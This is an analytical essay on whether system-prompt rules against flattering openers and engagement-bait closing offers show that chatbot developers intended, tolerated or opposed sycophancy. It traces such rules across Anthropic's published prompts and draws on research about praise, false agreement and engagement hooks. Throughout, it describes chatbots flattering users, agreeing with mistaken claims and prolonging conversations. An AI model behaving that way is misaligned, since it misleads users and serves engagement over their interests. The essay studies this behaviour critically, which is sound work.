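# What system-prompt instructions against flattery reveal about developers' intentions

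## System prompts, flattering openers and closing offers

A system prompt is standing text that an AI developer places before the user's first message to steer how a chatbot replies. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use system prompts to give the model current facts and set its manner. Some of the prompts that have become public, through the companies or through leaks, contain instructions not to open a reply by praising the user's question or end it by offering more help. Critics suspect that companies encourage both habits to keep people talking. The instructions are therefore relevant to whether the companies wanted these habits, tolerated them, or tried to get rid of them.

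### What a system prompt changes

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes a reply by continuing the text it is given. When someone opens a chat and types a question, that text usually already begins with instructions that the developer wrote and the user does not see. Real Python's entry *system prompt* describes these instructions as outranking anything the user types. Some programming interfaces take them as the first message of the conversation, others as a separate field. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains how developers can now also add an instruction partway through a session without changing the opening text.

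Suppose a user asks a model with no instructions about tone, "How long should I boil an egg?" The model might reply, "Great question! Seven minutes gives a soft yolk and ten a firm one. Would you like me to suggest some breakfast recipes?" The developer then adds one sentence to the system prompt, "Do not open by complimenting the user's question." If the model complies, another user who asks the same question gets the same reply without the compliment. The reply still ends with the offer of recipes, because the new sentence did not mention offers. The developer's sentence is a suppression instruction, a line that tells the model not to do something it would otherwise tend to do.

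Which system prompt the model reads depends on how a person reaches it. Most people use a consumer app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, which runs the model with the company's own system prompt and features. Outside developers use the API, a programming interface through which their software calls the model, normally without the consumer app's system prompt, and they can write their own. In a sample call from an older edition of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the developer's whole system prompt is "Respond only in Spanish." and the user's message is a greeting in English. The current page of the same title explains that every conversation in Anthropic's own apps starts with a system prompt, that Anthropic revises it from time to time to improve replies, and that these revisions do not apply to the API. Adding a line against compliments to the app's prompt would therefore change nothing for a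 business calling the same model through the API.

### Prompting and post-training

Editing a system prompt changes only the text that the model reads. If a developer deletes the instruction against compliments, the compliments are likely to return, because the model itself hasn't changed. To change the model, the developer has to train it further.

Post-training shapes a chatbot's manner more than any other stage. A model that has only learned to predict text is not yet a helpful assistant, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns it into one. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal replies written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The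 scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

One common source of such scores is a reward model. People pick the reply they prefer from each pair, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the scores used to train the chatbot. The chatbot can therefore pick up whatever these people happen to like, including things nobody at the company asked for. According to *PARROT* (2025), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that models trained on human comparisons gave extra weight to answers that matched the user's beliefs.

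Changing a system prompt is also faster than changing the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users far more than the company intended. Late on a Sunday night, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Training a corrected model is a larger job than restoring an existing one.

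### Compliments at the start

Opener praise means starting a reply by complimenting the user's question or idea, as in "Great question!" It is narrower than warmth. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) define praise as a positive evaluation of the user or of something the user has done. This includes "That is a brilliant insight" but not "I understand why you feel that way."

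Whether praise is excessive depends on who receives it and for what. Solving a sum merits some encouragement for a five-year-old but not for an engineer. Vennemeyer and colleagues measure excess praise by estimating the quality of the user's contribution, V, and the ability expected of that user, E, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The warranted praise, W, rises with V − E up to a ceiling. If P is the praise the model gave, the excess is max(0, P − W), so a reply that praises less than is warranted scores zero. They compute this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, then add the three scores using weights fitted to human judgments.

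By this measure, GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 15.1% of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%. The rate varied widely by topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 0.3% of replies to chemistry questions but in 41.9% of replies to users who offered moral reasoning. Merit made surprisingly little difference to how much praise the models gave. For GPT-5.4, warranted praise was nearly 200 times as high in the most deserving tenth of exchanges as in the least deserving tenth, but the praise it gave was only about four times as high. These figures cover praise anywhere in a reply, mostly for answers and opinions that simulated users had put forward, so they don't show how often a chatbot says "Great question!" The researchers also stress that the cut-off for "excessive" is a matter of judgment.

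Praise that is only loosely tied to merit is poor feedback, but that does not make it sinister, because much courtesy is loosely tied to merit too. A shop assistant who says "good choice" is being pleasant, and a kind word about a nervous beginner's first question may lead them to ask a second. *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), a paper on generating conversations, lists encouragement among the ordinary things people do when they talk, along with declining a proposal and changing the subject.

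A company could deliberately use flattery to bring users back. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite earlier research in which praise from computers affected people's mood and trust even when they recognised it as insincere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) classes hollow compliments such as "You're so insightful!" as a dark pattern, a design term for an interface feature that manipulates users.

### Offers at the end

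An opt-in offer ends a reply by proposing a further step, which the chatbot takes only if the user agrees, as in "Would you like me to turn this into a table?" Offers are as ordinary in conversation as encouragement. Someone who has just received twelve rows of figures may well want a table and may not know that the chatbot can make one. Offering the table also keeps the reply shorter than including it unasked would.

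But a question invites an answer, and each answer lengthens the conversation. Lila Shroff, in an *Atlantic* article quoted in NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers*, asked a chatbot for headache tips and got them along with a prodding follow-up question. Some offers go further and withhold what they advertise. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* collected examples from early 2026, including a promise to reveal a "life changing hack" and a teaser about one mistake that stylists make with a particular haircut, a mistake that a helpful adviser would have explained in the answer. Some users complained that the promised information never came.

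*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to draw the line. Its test of chatbot behaviour counts a reply as containing an "engagement hook" if it tries to prolong the chat, bring the user back later or make the user emotionally dependent, beyond what the user's request called for. The egg-boiler's breakfast recipes are hard to classify this way, because nobody asked for them, yet few people would feel manipulated. The test has a separate item for flattery, which 26 models failed in 54% of checks. Everyday rates may be much lower, because the researchers picked queries that tend to provoke the behaviours they were testing for.

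### Flattery of manner and flattery of substance

In the literature on AI, sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Opening praise is its most visible form and often its least harmful. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes praise from false agreement with an example in which a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model replies that the user is brilliant and the answer is indeed 5. A model could also praise the user and still give the right answer, 6, or confirm the 5 without any praise.

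The same researchers looked for this separation inside several openly available models. They compared the models' internal activity in replies with and without praise, did the same for agreement with false claims, and then added or subtracted the resulting patterns while the models were writing. Turning praise up or down barely affected agreement, and vice versa. Most of the test material was simple arithmetic and plain facts, which is very different from a conversation about a failing marriage. Still, the result gives a reason to expect that a developer could stop a chatbot from saying "Great question!" without changing how readily it agrees.

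Unwarranted agreement is often a more serious problem than a flattering opener or a closing offer. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues, who put questions about personal conflicts to 11 models. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. A chatbot that wrongly tells such a person they did nothing wrong has failed them, even if its tone is dry. An opt-in offer can follow an accurate but unwelcome answer, so it need not be sycophantic.

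Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that "sycophancy" in its older use meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes a person with a motive. Applied to a chatbot, the word describes only behaviour, and any motive behind the compliments belongs to the people who built the product.

### Why suspicion leads to the system prompt

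Critics usually suspect that the motive is engagement optimization, which means shaping a product so that people use it longer or more often. Chatbot companies have commercial reasons to want this. MediaCat UK cites OpenAI figures indicating that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, and suspects that the teaser endings serve to bring more of them back. The magazine also says the endings may have arisen without anyone designing them.

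Some evidence suggests that what a chatbot says can keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports that manipulative replies to a user's goodbye can raise engagement in companion apps, but risk a backlash when the pressure is obvious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tended to continue longer after messages that ascribed grand significance, but this correlation doesn't show that the messages were the cause. Neither result concerns polite compliments or offers of recipes from a general assistant. Even if such habits do prolong conversations, they may have arisen by accident.

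Ben Grosser and Søren Pold take the stronger view that ChatGPT's pattern of opening answers with validation and closing them with a question is carefully engineered to keep users in conversation. Grosser presents their argument in *New Paper on ChatGPT’s “Praise/Prompt Envelope” and How It Keeps You Talking*. They conversed with ChatGPT and analysed its replies, which can establish that the pattern exists but not who put it there or why, because a designed pattern and an accidental one would look the same in the replies.

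The companies hold the records that could tell them apart: the training examples, the reward signals and their weights, and the results of product tests. OpenAI's account says it tries versions of a model on small groups of users and compares them by ratings and "usage patterns". A researcher could learn a great deal about intent from those results and the discussions about them, but outsiders generally cannot read them. According to MIT Media Lab's *The chatbot delusion crisis*, MIT researchers studying how chatbots might worsen a mental-health crisis had no privileged access to company data and used chatbots to play the users instead.

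System prompts are among the few internal instructions that become public, and they are written in plain language, so readers need no technical skill to see what the developer was asking for. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, compared them to documentation that the companies never thought to publish elsewhere, and enjoyed lines that hint at an annoying habit the developer had tried to correct. The published texts are incomplete, since Anthropic releases only one version of the core prompt for each current model and uses others in many chats.

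### Intended, tolerated or unwanted

A habit is intended if the developer aimed for it. For example, a product team that wants longer conversations might write training examples that all end in an offer, test several versions of the model, and keep the one whose users send the most messages.

Developers tolerate flattery if they know about it and could reduce it but leave it in. For example, nobody sets out to make a model flatter users, but testers report that it calls every question great. An engineer proposes a fix, and the company releases the model unchanged because users rate the flattering version slightly higher. VentureBeat's *Darkness rising the hidden dangers of AI sycophancy and dark patterns* warns that the pursuit of profit and engagement may lead developers to "introduce or tolerate" such behaviour.

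A flattering opener is unwanted if the developer tried to remove it. For example, a company might discover after release that its reward model had favoured replies that begin with a compliment. It might then add a line to the system prompt that week and correct the scoring before training the next model.

These interpretations apply to one habit at one company at a particular time. A company may try to remove compliments while its designers deliberately add closing offers, and it may tolerate a habit for a year before deciding to act.

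## What an instruction against a habit can show about intent

Willison (2025) wrote in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that system prompts remind him of warning signs, which tend to hint that somebody once did something very stupid. He added that a system prompt can often be read as a list of what the model used to do before its developer told it not to.

Willison was reading the prompt that Anthropic had just published for two new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its last paragraph, Anthropic forbids Claude to start a reply by calling a question, idea or observation good, great, fascinating or profound, and adds, "It skips the flattery and responds directly." Several other passages fit Willison's remark. Anthropic repeatedly discourages bulleted lists, presumably because Claude kept producing them. It also asks Claude to avoid asking more than one question per reply,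 which Willison took as a hint that Claude had been a little too pushy in the past.

### Four claims behind one line

Someone who reads the line about flattery may conclude that Anthropic never wanted Claude to flatter people. That conclusion combines four claims:

- The habit existed. Without the line, the model opened with compliments often enough to matter.
- Somebody at the company noticed.
- Somebody wanted fewer compliments in this product.
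- The company as a whole did not want the compliments.

The line is good evidence that somebody wanted fewer compliments in the product, because people normally write instructions to get what they ask for. But it shows nothing about what Anthropic wanted for businesses that use the API.

Somebody had probably also noticed the model flattering users, though this is less certain. A person who had never seen a chatbot flatter users would have little reason to forbid it. They might still have added the instruction as a precaution, so the best check is to run the model without it and count the compliments.

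The claim about the company as a whole needs much more evidence. Suppose a restaurant chain pays its waiters a commission on desserts. Customers at one branch complain that the waiters are pushy, and the manager tells the waiters to stop pressing people to order dessert. Her instruction is good evidence that the waiters did this and that she disliked it, but the chain still pays the commission. To learn what the chain wants, one would have to look at how it pays its staff and what it did when the complaints reached head office. For a chatbot, one would look at what the company rewarded in training and whether it corrected the next model.

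### An illustrative calculation

An instruction against a habit is evidence that the company didn't intend the habit. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often companies write such instructions when they dislike a habit than when they want it. Nobody has measured those rates, so this example uses invented numbers.

Imagine 3,000 companies whose models all picked up the habit of opening with compliments during development. A third of the companies intended the habit, a third tolerate it and a third do not want it. Suppose 5% of the companies that intended the habit have an instruction against it in their system prompt, perhaps because two teams disagreed. The figure is 30% for companies that tolerate the habit, because adding a line of text takes almost no effort, and 60% for companies that do not want it.

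That makes 50, 300 and 600 companies with the instruction, or 950 in all. If someone finds the instruction at one of these companies and knows nothing else about it, the chance that the company intended the habit is 50 in 950, or about 5%. The chance that it tolerates the habit is about 32%, and the chance that it does not want it is about 63%. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

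Here H is one of the three readings (intended, tolerated or unwanted) and E is the discovery of the instruction. P(H) is the probability of that reading before the discovery, one third for each. P(E | H) is the chance of finding the instruction if that reading is true, and P(E) is the overall chance of finding it, about 0.32.

Now suppose that, among the companies with the instruction, the compliments are still there months later at 90% of those that intended the habit, 70% of those that tolerate it and 30% of those that do not want it. That leaves 45, 210 and 180 companies, so the probabilities become about 10%, 48% and 41%. The company is still unlikely to have intended the habit, but it is now more likely to be tolerating the compliments than trying to remove them.

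Not finding an instruction is weaker evidence than finding one, because a developer who dislikes a habit can train it out instead of writing a rule. In the example, 950 of the companies that intended the habit and 400 of those that do not want it have no instruction. The absence of an instruction favours "intended" over "unwanted" by only 2.4 to 1, whereas its presence favours "unwanted" by 12 to 1. If instructions were half as common in all three groups, finding one would still favour "unwanted" by 12 to 1, but not finding one would favour "intended" by only 1.4 to 1.

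If the habit persists, the developer has evidently not trained it out, so a missing instruction is stronger evidence that the habit is intended. With the same persistence rates as before, the habit becomes about seven times as likely to be intended as unwanted.

The table shows how the results change with the assumptions. Each entry gives the percentages for intended, tolerated and unwanted, in that order.

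| Change to the example | After finding the instruction | If the habit also persists for months |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 / 32 / 63 | 10 / 48 / 41 |
| The reader starts out suspicious, at 60 / 30 / 10 | 17 / 50 / 33 | 25 / 58 / 17 |
| 20% of companies that intended the habit write the instruction, instead of 5% | 18 / 27 / 55 | 32 / 37 / 32 |
| 60% of companies that tolerate the habit write it, instead of 30% | 4 / 48 / 48 | 7 / 65 / 28 |
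| The habit persists at 70% of companies that do not want it, instead of 30% | 5 / 32 / 63 | 7 / 31 / 62 |

The instruction lowers the suspicious reader's confidence that the company intended the habit from 60% to 17%, so it should change even a critic's mind considerably. The habit's persistence is weak evidence of intent if retraining is so slow that unwanted habits also usually last for months.

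The main weakness of this inference is that companies may often write rules against habits they want. If 20% of companies do this, and the habit persists anyway, the three readings end up almost equally likely, as they were at the start of the example.

### Objections

Developers sometimes write a rule before anything has gone wrong. The Claude 4 prompt forbids help with weapons and malicious code even if the person seems to have a good reason for asking, and Willison read this as an attempt to stop people from tricking the model. The line on flattery may also be preventive. Willison connected it to ChatGPT's problem with flattery a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic may have wanted to keep Claude from developing the same problem, even if Claude rarely flattered anyone.

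If the rule was preventive, it is not evidence that Claude had the habit or that anybody had noticed it. But in that case it is even less likely that Anthropic wanted the compliments, because a company has no reason to ban in advance something it hopes for. The wording suggests that the rule was at least partly a correction, since somebody who forbids "fascinating" and "profound" by name has probably read replies that contained them.

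Another possibility is that Anthropic wrote the line for the people who read its published prompts, because a rule against flattery makes a company look responsible. Anthropic also chooses which parts of its prompts to publish, and Willison was disappointed that it had left out the text describing Claude's tools.

But the line is also an instruction to the model. If the model follows it, the compliments disappear from the app, and a company that profited from them would give up money to make a good impression. Willison also examined a leaked copy of the full Claude 4 prompt, which began with the same material as the published one. If the copy was genuine, Anthropic was using the rules it had published. The objection is stronger when the company gives up little. If compliments do little to keep people talking and closing offers do a lot, a company could ban the compliments, take the credit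 and keep the offers.

A third worry is that the company may have wanted fewer compliments for reasons unrelated to users' welfare. The prompt tells Claude not to explain why it declines a request, because doing so "comes across as preachy and annoying". Anthropic may have banned flattery because it is annoying too. It may also have wanted shorter replies, since every needless sentence uses the company's computing time.

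Anthropic did not want the compliments, whichever of these motives it had, but the motive matters for predicting what the company will do next. A company that bans compliments only to save words has no reason to stop its model from agreeing with users' mistakes, because agreement can be as short as disagreement. It might also drop the ban if a test showed that compliments brought in subscribers.

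The fourth objection is that large companies divide the work among teams. One team may train the model to earn high ratings from users, who enjoy compliments, while the team that runs the app reads complaints about gushing and adds an instruction against it. The second team would sincerely want the flattery to stop, but the company would still be training the model to flatter. If this happens often, the 5% in the example is too low.

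This objection can be answered only in part. Once the team that runs the app has added a line in response to complaints, the company cannot plausibly claim that nobody knew about the compliments. If the training team then learns that the line conflicts with what it rewards and changes the rewards, the company is evidently trying to get rid of the compliments, but if the team changes nothing for a year, the line was only a local repair. Until the conflict is resolved, it is unclear what the company as a whole intends about compliments, or whether it intends anything.

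### What a company can intend

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List distinguishes three things that people may mean when they attribute a belief or a wish to a group: aggregate, common and corporate attitudes. An aggregate attitude is a summary of what the members think. If a poll found that most of Anthropic's employees disliked flattering openers, that would be an aggregate attitude. An attitude is common if every member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe this of one another, and so on. A corporate attitude belongs to the organisation itself, as an agent with beliefs, goals and the ability to act on them.

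Claims about what a developer intended are usually about the attitude of the company as a whole, because that attitude guides what the company trains and releases. It can differ from what the people inside the company want. Suppose three managers have to decide whether to release a flattering version of a model. They vote on whether users' ratings should decide which version to release, and whether the flattering version has the higher ratings.

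| | Ratings should decide | The flattering version rates higher | Release the flattering version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company follows the majority on the two questions, it releases the flattering version, although Ben and Carla both oppose releasing it. The managers are fictional, but the pattern of votes comes from List. He and Philip Pettit proved that, except in special cases, no voting rule can guarantee that a group's positions on connected questions are complete and consistent if each position depends only on the members' views on that question.

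A company could intend something that most of its employees have never thought about. List gives the example of a state whose intelligence services act on matters most citizens have never considered. So even if an employee sincerely says that no colleague ever wanted the chatbot to flatter people, the company may still have wanted it to.

List argues that anyone who claims a group is an agent must show that its behaviour is coherent enough to look like the pursuit of goals. He thinks commercial corporations arguably pass this test, and he allows for local lapses in coherence. A company whose training leads its model to give compliments, but whose system prompt forbids them, may have such a lapse. It could be an agent in most respects and still have no settled attitude to compliments.

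Other philosophers have asked when people who work together share an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*, more and more of them accept that individual intentions do not add up to a collective one, even if everybody knows what the others intend. For Michael Bratman, a shared intention requires, among other things, that each person intends the plans to fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who both intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. They do not yet share an intention to paint it. If one team at a company rewards compliments and another forbids them, the teams are in much the same position, and neither team's plan can be treated as the company's.

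The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a graduate student whose research money comes from the United States' effort to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and does not care about the race. Likewise, the person who wrote the instruction against flattery may have wanted tidier replies and had no view on the company's larger aims.

A group can also produce an effect that none of its members intended. Many polluters, each pursuing their own projects, may together do severe damage to the environment. A model's habit of complimenting users could arise in a similar way if users rate friendly responses highly, engineers train on the ratings and managers release the version with the best score. This would explain how the habit began, but it explains less well why the habit continues once somebody has written an instruction against it.

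### Intended effects and side effects

Suppose a company decides to train its model on users' ratings, knowing that this will produce more compliments. The company may still not have intended the compliments, because people foresee many effects of their actions that they do not aim at.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* uses two bombers to illustrate the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it. The first kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The second attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. Both foresee the deaths, but only the first intends them.

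*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on intention in law, gives a useful test for distinguishing intended effects from foreseen side effects. An action at least partly fails if an intended effect does not occur, but its success does not depend on a foreseen side effect, even one the person would have welcomed.

If the newly trained model earned excellent ratings without complimenting anyone, a company that wanted compliments in order to keep people talking would consider it at least partly a failure, while a company that only wanted good ratings would be satisfied. If the second company had known that its model gave compliments and could have reduced them, it was tolerating them. An instruction against compliments is hard to reconcile with wanting them, because the company's plan would fail if the instruction worked.

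The test is harder to apply when the compliments themselves earn the ratings. A company may not care about compliments in themselves and still use them to get ratings, and people intend their means as well as their ends. Philosophers call this sort of difficulty the problem of closeness. Some effects are so close to the means that it is unclear whether someone could intend the means without intending the effect, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. If users prefer a version because it flatters them, and the company releases it because users prefer it, the flattery could reasonably be described as either "intended" or "tolerated". Internal documents might not settle which description is right, because two people could agree on everything the company knew and did and still choose different words.

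Whether people call a side effect intentional probably depends on whether they disapprove of it. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In both, the chairman approves a profitable programme and says he does not care at all how it affects the environment. In the story where the programme harmed the environment, 82% of readers said he had harmed it intentionally. In the story where it helped, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally.

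Knobe found a similar split among 42 people when he replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who does not care whether his order puts soldiers in danger or takes them out of it. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) repeated the chairman experiment with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population and found an even wider gap. 90.5% called the harm intentional, and 92.5% said the help was not. They note that researchers still disagree about whether people who answer this way are making a mistake.

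A company that pursues ratings and does not care whether its chatbot flatters people is much like Knobe's chairman. Critics who consider the flattery harmful are likely to call it intentional, while users who enjoy it are unlikely to. It is therefore clearer to say what the company was trying to achieve, what it knew, and what it did about the flattery.

A company that foresaw the habit without intending it may still be to blame for it. Calling civilian deaths a side effect does not clear the people who dropped the bombs of responsibility, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people who foresee such harm must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. A line in a system prompt is about the easiest way to reduce flattery. Accepting lower ratings to train the compliments out would be much stronger evidence that a company did not want them.

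## Anthropic's published prompts: rules added and removed, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can't watch Anthropic retrain its models, but they can see which rules change in its published prompts. If Anthropic forbids compliments in one model's prompt and omits the rule from the next, it may have trained the compliments out in the meantime, or it may have decided to tolerate them.

Anthropic publishes the current and earlier core prompts of its chat apps, so readers can see which instructions were removed as well as which were added. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes one way to compare them. Willison copies each prompt into a Git repository, which records changes to files, and gives each copy the original prompt's date. GitHub can then show the differences between any two versions. He has OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna summarise the changes,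 partly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions.

Anthropic now gives each model its own page, and some pages have several dated prompts. As of October 2025, its older archive page had no dates, so for 2024 and early 2025 the best guide to a prompt's age is the model named in it. The table tracks eight rules across the prompts.

| Rule for Claude | Found in | Later history |
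|---|---|---|
| Do not start with filler such as "Certainly!" or "Great!" | First Sonnet 3.5 prompts, 2024 | Absent from Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 |
| Do not announce that you are being direct or honest | Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 | Absent from Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 |
| Do not always ask a question, and ask no more than one | Sonnet 3.5, October 2024 | Still in Opus 5, November 2026 |
| Do not start by calling a question or idea good | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Absent from Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |
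| Do not automatically agree with ideas or praise them | Revised Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 prompts, summer 2025 | Absent from Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |
| Do not thank people for reaching out or ask them to keep talking | Fable 5, June 2026 | Absent from Opus 5, July 2026, and Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
| Do not ask people to stay when they want to stop | Opus 5, July 2026 | Still in Opus 5, November 2026 |
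| Do not say "genuinely" or "honestly" | Opus 5, July 2026 | Still in Opus 5, November 2026 |

### From "Certainly!" to "fascinating"

In its first published prompts for Claude Sonnet 3.5, Anthropic told the model to leave out "unnecessary affirmations or filler phrases" such as "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!", and to avoid starting with "Certainly" in any way. The much shorter prompts for Opus 3 and Haiku 3 have no such rule. Anthropic was probably correcting a habit of Sonnet 3.5, since a general policy on openers would have applied to all three models.

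The ban on filler shows that Anthropic was paying attention to empty opening words in 2024, though filler is not quite the same as praise. "Certainly!" is not a compliment, and even "Great!" may only mean that the request is clear.

By October 2024 Anthropic had released a new version of Sonnet 3.5, rewritten much of the prompt and dropped the ban. The new prompt gave a general instruction to avoid rote phrases and banned announcements such as "I aim to be direct and honest". It listed ten of these, most of them nearly identical, with "NEVER" in capitals. Anthropic had probably seen many replies that began this way. The model may have started making these announcements because earlier prompts had told it to respond "directly", or the new version may have picked up the phrase in some other way.

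The prompt for Sonnet 3.7, which came out in February 2025, had neither ban and no rule about praise.

Anthropic added the rule against flattering openers with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025. The rule forbade words such as "fascinating" and "any other positive adjective", so it covered far more compliments than the 2024 ban did, but it allowed Claude to say "Certainly!"

Anthropic then revised both prompts. The revised versions do not mention Opus 4.1, so Anthropic probably wrote them before it released that model in August. It kept the rule on openers and added instructions against flattery in the substance of Claude's answers. Claude was to assess theories critically "rather than automatically agreeing or praising them", point out errors, and give honest feedback even if the person would not enjoy hearing it. Wanting shorter answers would not explain these additions, so they are good evidence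 that Anthropic, in the summer of 2025, objected to more than the tone of Claude's first sentence.

A few months later, Anthropic left both the rule on openers and the passages on agreement out of the first prompts for Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and Haiku 4.5, released in October. It kept a narrower instruction not to reinforce the beliefs of someone who may be losing touch with reality. The Opus 4.1 prompt on the same archive page still had the rule and the passages. So for a while in the autumn of 2025, whether Claude had an instruction against flattery depended on which model the user picked.

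Anthropic later dropped the rule from the Opus line as well. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the page for that model, has three versions of the prompt, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The instructions on tone are to be warm but willing to disagree, with no mention of compliments. The change must therefore have come between August 2025 and July 2026.

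### The hotfix account

Drew Breunig, who blogs about how companies build software on language models, calls temporary rules like these hotfixes. A hotfix is a short prompt line that corrects a fault until the company can train a later model without the fault. On this account, a deletion is a good sign because the model no longer needs the reminder.

Breunig formed the idea while reading the prompt for Sonnet 3.7. Several lines dealt with "gotchas", trick questions known for fooling language models. Anthropic told Claude to number letters one by one when counting them, and to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case someone had altered a detail. In a line about poetry, Anthropic warned against clichéd images and predictable rhymes.

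When Claude 4 came out, Breunig (2025) compared the prompts and found that all of these lines were gone. He then asked the new model how many R's are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly. He concluded that Anthropic had "almost certainly" used post-training to deal with the old faults.

His conclusion is plausible, but one correct answer is weak evidence for it, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. If it gets the question wrong with probability p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that failed 95% of the time would still pass a single attempt 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, 30 correct answers in a row would make a failure rate above about 10% implausible, and 300 would do the same for a rate above about 1%.

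"Strawberry" is also the most famous question of its kind. Claude 4 could have learned the answer from web pages that make fun of earlier chatbots, and still miscount the letters in a less famous word. To rule this out, Breunig would have needed to try other words. He would also have needed to run Sonnet 3.7 without the counting line, because if it still got the answer right, the line was unnecessary and Anthropic could have deleted it without any new training. His check does make it less likely that Anthropic had given up on the problem and let the old mistake return in full.

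Willison's comparison of the prompts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 contains a clearer example. The older prompt included a sentence stating that Donald Trump was president of the United States. Without it, Opus 4.6 would deny that he was, because it had information about his false claim to have won the 2020 election but no reliable information about later events. Opus 4.7 had reliable information up to January 2026, and Anthropic removed the sentence. Training almost certainly made that sentence redundant. It is harder to judge whether training has made a rule against flattery redundant, because a model that can recognize an ordinary question may still call it great.

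The published prompts also suggest that hotfixes can last longer than Breunig's account implies. A version of the counting line was already in the Sonnet 3.5 prompts of October 2024. It stayed in the prompt for Sonnet 3.7 and was removed with Claude 4. If it was a hotfix, Anthropic released a new model without making the permanent fix.

Some faults also seem to come back. By February 2025, Anthropic had removed its 2024 ban on Claude announcing its honesty. In the Opus 5 prompt of July 2026, it forbade Claude to say "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward", on the grounds that such words "come off as disingenuous". The two bans are worded differently but target much the same habit. So even if Anthropic did train flattering openers out of Sonnet 4.5, a later model could acquire them again.

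The ban on "honestly" is also in the prompt for Fable 5.1, which belongs to a more capable line of models than Opus. Anthropic already knew about the problem, because the same ban was in the Opus 5 prompt more than five weeks before Fable 5.1 launched. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, treats the ban as a new hotfix and supposes that the habit was hard to train out or was reported too late. Given the earlier ban, either the training of Fable 5.1 was already too far along or, as Breunig suggests, the habit is hard to train out. He recommends watching whether the line survives into the next generation, which is a better test than the strawberry question because it commits him to a prediction in advance.

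### Was the flattery rule a response to GPT-4o?

Breunig thinks the rule against flattering openers was "clearly inspired" by OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o about a month earlier. By his account, the episode came too late for Anthropic to retrain Claude 4, so the company added a line to the prompt.

The timing fits Breunig's explanation, since Anthropic had no rule about praise in February 2025, OpenAI released its flattering update in April, and Anthropic had a rule in May. But Breunig offers no other evidence, so "clearly" is too strong. In 2024, long before the GPT-4o episode, Anthropic had already noticed empty openers and forbidden Claude to start with "Great!"

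The 2024 ban doesn't refute Breunig either. It targeted filler, and it had been out of the Sonnet prompts for about seven months when the new rule appeared, so something made Anthropic return to the subject and concentrate on praise. My best guess, which is hard to check, is that Claude had some tendency to compliment people, and the news about ChatGPT persuaded somebody at Anthropic that this was worth a line in the prompt. A draft of the rule from before the GPT-4o update would show that Breunig is wrong.

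Judging Anthropic's intentions requires knowing whether it tolerated this flattery before banning it, and the rule's wording would be the same either way. If testers found that Claude 4 called too many questions fascinating, and Anthropic banned this before release, then the habit was unwanted from the start. But if Sonnet 3.7 had been doing it since February, and Anthropic knew but acted only when flattery became a scandal elsewhere, then Anthropic had tolerated the habit for about three months.

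### Why a rule might disappear

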